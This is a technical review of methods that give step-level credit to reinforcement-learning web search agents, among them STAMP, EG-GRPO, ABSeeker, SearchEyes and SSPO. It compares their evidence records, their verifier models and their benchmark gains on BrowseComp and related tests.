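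These figures compare the rollouts at the end, whereas local credit compares them search by search and can pick up a few more differences. The restricted versions also received less credit in total, because Huang and colleagues did not scale up the remaining credit. The experiment therefore can't show how useful tied groups are per unit of credit. It suggests that questions on which the agent never finds anything need another remedy, such as more varied rollouts or the few expert demonstrations that Han and colleagues used.

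In groups with mixed outcomes, evidence credit corrects the kind of errors shown in the fragrance example. In this test, those errors seem to hurt the agent's performance more than the groups with no outcome signal do.

### Better at finding evidence than at using it

To find out what the agent had learned, Huang and colleagues compared the outcome-only agent with the local-coverage agent on 1,200 more questions built in the same way.

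| | Outcome only | Local coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 27.5% | 32.0% |
| Questions with no evidence found | 616 | 551 |
| Questions with all evidence found | 142 | 167 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

The local-coverage agent found more evidence with almost the same number of searches, so most of the improvement must come from better queries. However, when the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers had similar F1 scores. Training seems to have improved how the agent searches for evidence without improving how it uses that evidence. The F1 comparison is approximate because each agent reaches a given coverage on a different set of questions.

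This division makes sense because local credit changes only the query tokens, so the agent still learns to read passages and draw conclusions from them only through the final answer. Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, found a similar imbalance with a reward for covering search queries written by a 72-billion-parameter model. The share of multi-hop questions for which the agent retrieved the answer rose by 6.3 points, but EM rose by only 1.6.

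The coverage figures probably favour the agent that trained on coverage. Of the 1,200 questions, 507 share at least some annotated evidence with the training set. Coverage also counts only the annotated passages, even when another passage gives the same fact. One question asks where Rosenstone has been a professor since 1966. The local-coverage agent's first search returned an introduction naming the California Institute of Technology, which was enough to answer the question but gave a coverage of only 0.5. Its second search returned the annotated passage about his career and raised coverage to 1. The outcome-only agent found the introduction on its third search, stopped with coverage at 0.5, and gave the same correct answer.

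## STAMP and long searches on synthesised questions

In the controlled test of evidence annotations, the agents searched about two and a half times per question. An agent looking for an obscure fact on the open web may need dozens of searches and page visits, but it usually gets a single reward for its final answer. Credit for individual steps should matter more in these longer searches. The annotations can also take less work to produce, because developers often build the training questions from chains of known facts and only have to keep the chains.

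### One reward for dozens of steps

The main benchmark for long searches is OpenAI's BrowseComp, whose questions combine several vague conditions that together fit only one answer. In *Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization for Deep Search Agents*, Haoze Wu, Chuqiao Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, and it averaged 38 turns per BrowseComp question.

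Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *STAMP* that 83.5% of the steps in correct runs uncovered none of the evidence recorded for the question, while 7% of the steps in failed runs did uncover some. At that rate, a failed run of 40 steps would contain about three useful steps, which GRPO penalises like the rest.

The remedies for short searches are harder to use on long ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues argue in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) that labelling steps to train a judge costs too much on a large and changing web, and that building trees of continuations is impractical when each run has dozens of tool calls.

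### Evidence left over from writing the questions

Few people write questions that take 40 steps to answer, so developers generate them from linked facts, as they do the short questions in the controlled test. A program can walk at random through a graph of facts and describe the entities it visits in vague terms, or it can start from a simple question and repeatedly replace a name with a fact about the entity named. Training normally discards the intermediate entities and keeps only the question and answer.

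An example question in *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a European tour that ended in the year a film about a US president came out. One of the continents on the tour is the link to a writer, whose study of African literature uses the word "polyphony". The agent has to name the journal that published this study. The record consists of seven claims, including that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012, that the film *Lincoln* came out that year, and that Ken Walibora published in *Research in African Literatures*.

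Raw graphs contain outdated sports affiliations and mergers that never went through, so Xu and colleagues had an automatic judge check each relation.

E-GRPO, an early method that reused such records, gives a failed run partial reward based on the share of recorded entities named in its reasoning. The reward still applies to the whole run, so it does not show which search found an entity. Under matched conditions, Xu and colleagues measured 20.9% accuracy for E-GRPO and 24.1% for plain GRPO.

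### How STAMP credits a step

STAMP, published in July 2026, uses a graph of entities in which each link is a single fact. Some entities are hidden, meaning the question does not name them. The agent has to cite web pages in its final answer. After the run, a verifier model reads those pages and decides which support each hidden entity and each fact. A fact counts only if the cited pages also support the hidden entities it connects.

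Each supported item, whether an entity or a fact, is worth 0.03, which STAMP divides equally among the pages that support it. A page's share goes to the action that first brought up its address, either in search results or by opening it. If $D_k$ is the set of cited pages that support item $k$, and $n_{k,t}$ of them first appeared at step $t$, the credit for the step is

$$c_t = \min\Big(0.10,\ \sum_k 0.03\,\frac{n_{k,t}}{|D_k|}\Big).$$

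If $A$ is the run's ordinary GRPO advantage, every token the agent wrote in step $t$ gets

$$\tilde A_t = A\,\big(1 + \operatorname{sign}(A)\,c_t\big).$$

The sign is 1 for a positive advantage and −1 for a negative one. A step that uncovered evidence therefore gets up to 10% more reinforcement in a good run and up to 10% less penalty in a bad one, but its advantage never changes sign.

On the fragrance question, the hidden entities are Britney Spears and McComb. Suppose an agent's first search finds a fragrance page that names Spears, and its fourth finds a biography that gives her birthplace. The agent cites both pages and answers correctly. Both pages support Spears, so each search gets 0.015 for that. The first page also supports the fact that Spears is the singer behind the fragrance, which brings the first search to 0.045. The biography also supports McComb and the fact that Spears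 was born there, which brings the fourth search to 0.075. If the run's advantage is +1.79, the first search gets +1.87, the fourth gets +1.92, and all other steps keep +1.79.

In a failed run that found and cited only the first page, the first search gets a credit of 0.06. This raises its advantage only from −0.45 to −0.42, so training still makes this good search less likely. The local coverage credit tested on short multi-hop questions made the advantage of a similar search positive. Like plain GRPO, STAMP gives no signal when every run in a group fails. It also gives no credit for a useful page that the agent found but did not cite.

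### GPT-5.1 as the verifier

The verifier, GPT-5.1, is an external teacher, but its task is narrower than that of the trained judges described earlier. It receives the correct entities and checks whether the pages support them, without judging whether a query was sensible. People reviewed 200 trajectories and found its judgements correct for 96.0% of entities and 97.3% of facts. GPT-5.1 also grades the final answers, including those of the GRPO baseline. All the agents had first imitated 1,500 runs by another strong model, Seed 2.0 Pro.

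Xu and colleagues also tried matching names and keywords literally instead of using GPT-5.1. This version scored below plain GRPO on all three benchmarks. It apparently also counted pages that the agent had not cited, so the lack of a language model may not be the only reason it scored lower.

### Gains that depend on the settings

The agents started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. They were trained on 2,600 synthesised questions. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and xbench-DeepSearch. The last column gives accuracy across all three, with each question weighted equally.

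| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 | 24.1 |
| GRPO with STAMP | 20.9 | 36.3 | 73.0 | 26.7 |
| STAMP, 0.01 per item | 17.8 | 29.4 | 69.0 | 22.9 |
| STAMP, 0.05 per item | 19.7 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 25.1 |
| STAMP, cap of 0.05 | 17.9 | 29.1 | 71.0 | 23.1 |
| STAMP, cap of 0.15 | 16.3 | 27.7 | 65.0 | 21.2 |

STAMP gains 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points over outcome-only training on the three benchmarks. The 3.0-point gain on xbench, which has 100 questions, is three more correct answers. The overall gain is 2.6 points, and the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of up to about 1.5 points.

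The results for other settings are a reason for caution. Xu and colleagues say the cap matters only when a lot of evidence turns up in one step, yet raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers the overall score by 5.5 points. Such a small change should hardly matter, so the drop may reflect variation of several points between training runs. They report one score per setting, on the same benchmarks they use for the main result, so part of the gain could come from picking the best setting on those benchmarks.

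Luo and colleagues ran STAMP as a baseline on their own training questions, which provides a useful outside check. With the same 30-billion-parameter model, STAMP beat GRPO by an average of 2.1 points over five benchmarks, but by only 0.5 points on BrowseComp and 1.7 on BrowseComp-ZH. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 0.9 points.

### EG-GRPO and states of knowledge

EG-GRPO rewards each step for the share of recorded claims it newly supports, much like evidence gain on short questions. Another model, Qwen-Flash, reads what the agent retrieved, whether or not the agent cited it, and finds the first result that supports each claim. In a small check of 67 claims, it judged 91% correctly. A step also gets discounted credit for claims the agent finds later.

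EG-GRPO then compares the step with other steps that agents took after finding exactly the same claims. This adapts GiGPO's comparison of recurring states to the web, where two runs rarely contain the same text but the agents may well have found the same facts. If too few steps match, it compares steps with the same number of known claims, or all steps on the question. It adds half of the resulting advantage to the ordinary outcome advantage, so a useful search in a failed run can receive a positive total.

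The average over five benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 34.3 with the 30-billion-parameter model and from 27.3 to 32.3 with the 4-billion-parameter one. Nearly half of the smaller model's gain comes from GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks with 103 text-only questions. Most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding claims, because the smaller model already reaches 31.6 when each step is compared with all others on the question.

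### ABSeeker and clues traced back from the answer

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) works without a record of how a question was constructed. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash the question and its answer and has the model search the web for the facts that connect them. For a question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, the model recovered six clues, including that L'Oréal bought the brand and that L'Oréal's founder graduated in 1904.

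DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scores every step. A reasonable step gets 1.0. Finding or verifying a clue adds 0.8, ruling out a wrong candidate adds 0.4, and wrongly dismissing a clue subtracts 0.8. A correct final answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, and all scores stay between 0 and 2. In one failed run, the step that linked ceramides to CeraVe scored 1.8, and a later step that abandoned CeraVe for a wrong candidate scored 0.2.

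During reinforcement learning, a step's advantage is its own normalised score plus a quarter of the next step's, a sixteenth of the one after that, and so on. The final answer therefore barely affects the advantages of steps more than a few turns earlier, and nearly all of the training signal comes from DeepSeek's judgments. Starting from the same checkpoint, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 37.3 on BrowseComp with these rewards and 33.5 with ordinary GRPO. Its mean score over five benchmarks was 56.2 with these rewards and 52.7 with GRPO.

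### SearchEyes and runs that found the same entity

*SearchEyes* (Jiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on questions that begin with an image. The agents search a closed collection in which each document describes one entity, so a program can identify which recorded entities a run has found without a judge. The method groups runs that retrieved the same entity and compares their final outcomes to compute an advantage within the group. The agent's tokens from the search that found the entity onwards receive 70% of this advantage and 30% of the ordinary one.

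This isolates what the agent did after finding the entity, but it can unfairly penalise the search that found it. Suppose two of five runs on the fragrance question find Spears and one of those two succeeds. Within the pair, the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. The good search in the failed run then gets −0.63, while a useless search in a run that found nothing gets only −0.45. Starting the comparison one step later would avoid this.

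The 9-billion-parameter agent still averaged 61.8 over four benchmarks, against 57.8 for GRPO. Without the comparison by entity it scored 59.1, so that comparison accounts for 2.7 of the 4.0-point gain. The rest comes from other changes to the training algorithm.

### SSPO and the agent as its own teacher

In SSPO, the agent scores its own steps after seeing the evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 first collects short pieces of evidence from the web, about five per question. After a failed run, a recent copy of the agent reads the question, the wrong answer and this evidence, and the program calculates how likely that copy would have been to write each step. If $P_T$ is the step's probability with this information and $P_S$ the probability without it, SSPO multiplies a negative advantage by

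$$w = \min\left(\frac{P_S}{P_T},\ 1.2\right).$$

Steps that become more probable given the evidence get a smaller penalty. The effect can be far larger than STAMP's 10% because the probabilities cover whole steps. If the evidence makes each token in a 200-token step 1% more likely, $w$ is 0.14 and most of the penalty disappears. SSPO leaves correct runs unchanged.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues did not train the agent to imitate its informed copy directly, because a model that sees the evidence hardly needs to search. In a test on 50 questions, seeing the evidence cut the average run from 17.7 turns to 3.5. Direct imitation shortened the agent's searches, and the agent scored 11.8 on a BrowseComp subset, compared with 12.8 under GRPO.

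SSPO's main result is an average of 46.0 over BrowseComp, GAIA and the factual benchmark FRAMES, against 43.6 for GRPO. This gain depends on the agent's copy seeing the evidence. On the BrowseComp subset, the full method scored 14.5, but SSPO scored 12.4, slightly below GRPO, when the copy saw only the wrong answer. A larger model supplies the evidence, so the agent teaches itself only in that it does the scoring.

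| Method | Source of the evidence record | Judge of the steps | GRPO | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Question synthesis | GPT-5.1 | 24.1 | 26.7 |
| EG-GRPO, 30B | Question synthesis | Qwen-Flash | 30.6 | 34.3 |
| ABSeeker | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| SearchEyes | Question synthesis | None, uses document identifiers | 57.8 | 61.8 |
| SSPO | DeepSeek-V3.2 | A copy of the agent | 43.6 | 46.0 |

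The gains range from 2.4 to 4.0 points, but the benchmarks and starting models differ, so they do not rank the methods.

### When the record lists only one route

An evidence record describes how a program built the question, but an agent may reach the answer another way. On the question about the journal, the agent could search for articles on polyphony in African literature and never identify the tour, which would leave four of the seven claims unfound.

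Agents often answer correctly without finding most of the recorded evidence. In Luo and colleagues' sample of runs, half of the correct ones had found less than 42% of the recorded claims. Xu and colleagues found that runs verifying none of the recorded evidence were still right 18% of the time. Some of these correct runs probably relied on memory or luck, but neither team separated them from runs that reached the answer by another valid route.

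The methods treat such runs differently. STAMP gives an unrecorded step its ordinary advantage without the small bonus. EG-GRPO can penalise the step. If all eight runs on a question are correct and four use an unrecorded route, the outcome advantage is 0 for every run, and the evidence reward alone pushes the agent towards the recorded route. ABSeeker gives reasonable exploration a neutral score of 1.0, but normalisation turns this into a penalty when the group's average is higher. SSPO protects alternative routes best, at least when they succeed, because it does not reweight correct runs.

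*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how an incomplete record affects performance. Its method, SAPO, gives more credit for entities that are closer to the answer in the graph. An 8-billion-parameter agent scored 22.2 on BrowseComp-ZH with SAPO and the full graph, and 19.7 with GRPO. The SAPO score fell to 19.4 with 10% of the entities deleted and to 17.9 with 30% deleted. On xbench, the same deletions made no difference. The drop from 22.2 to 17.9 is about 12 questions, so it suggests that gaps in the record matter but doesn't measure the effect precisely.

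One reply is to build questions without shortcuts. Liu, Feng and colleagues try to do this for their Chinese questions by checking that a search cannot reach an entity by skipping the one before it. This removes the shortcuts they test for, but another page on the web may still connect the facts.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, make the record more flexible. A language model turns the question into statements about unnamed entities, and any entity can satisfy a statement if the cited pages support it and it connects to the agent's answer. They also treat ignoring some of a question's conditions as a shortcut that training should discourage. This is reasonable when the agent needs those conditions to rule out other answers. But if only one article fits the description of the research on polyphony, identifying the tour just adds searches.

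### Synthesised questions and what users ask

Users rarely identify a tour by the release date of a film. They also ask for comparisons, recommendations and summaries that have no single correct answer. Liu, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SAPO does not apply to open-ended or subjective tasks, because it measures distance from a reference answer. STAMP and the other four methods also rely on reference answers.

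The main reply is that the skills transfer. ABSeeker was trained only on BrowseComp-style questions, but its step rewards also raised its GAIA score from 77.7 to 81.6. Zhang, Lv and colleagues report that their agents, trained on synthesised questions, also did well on open-ended research tasks and beat some agents trained on proprietary data. These results are more relevant to ordinary use than another gain on BrowseComp, whose questions closely resemble the training data.

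Developers could also train on real users' questions if those questions had verified answers. ABSeeker and SSPO would suit this best, because they use a language model to collect evidence after the question is written. Both would then depend on that model to find the right evidence, with no synthesis record to check it against.
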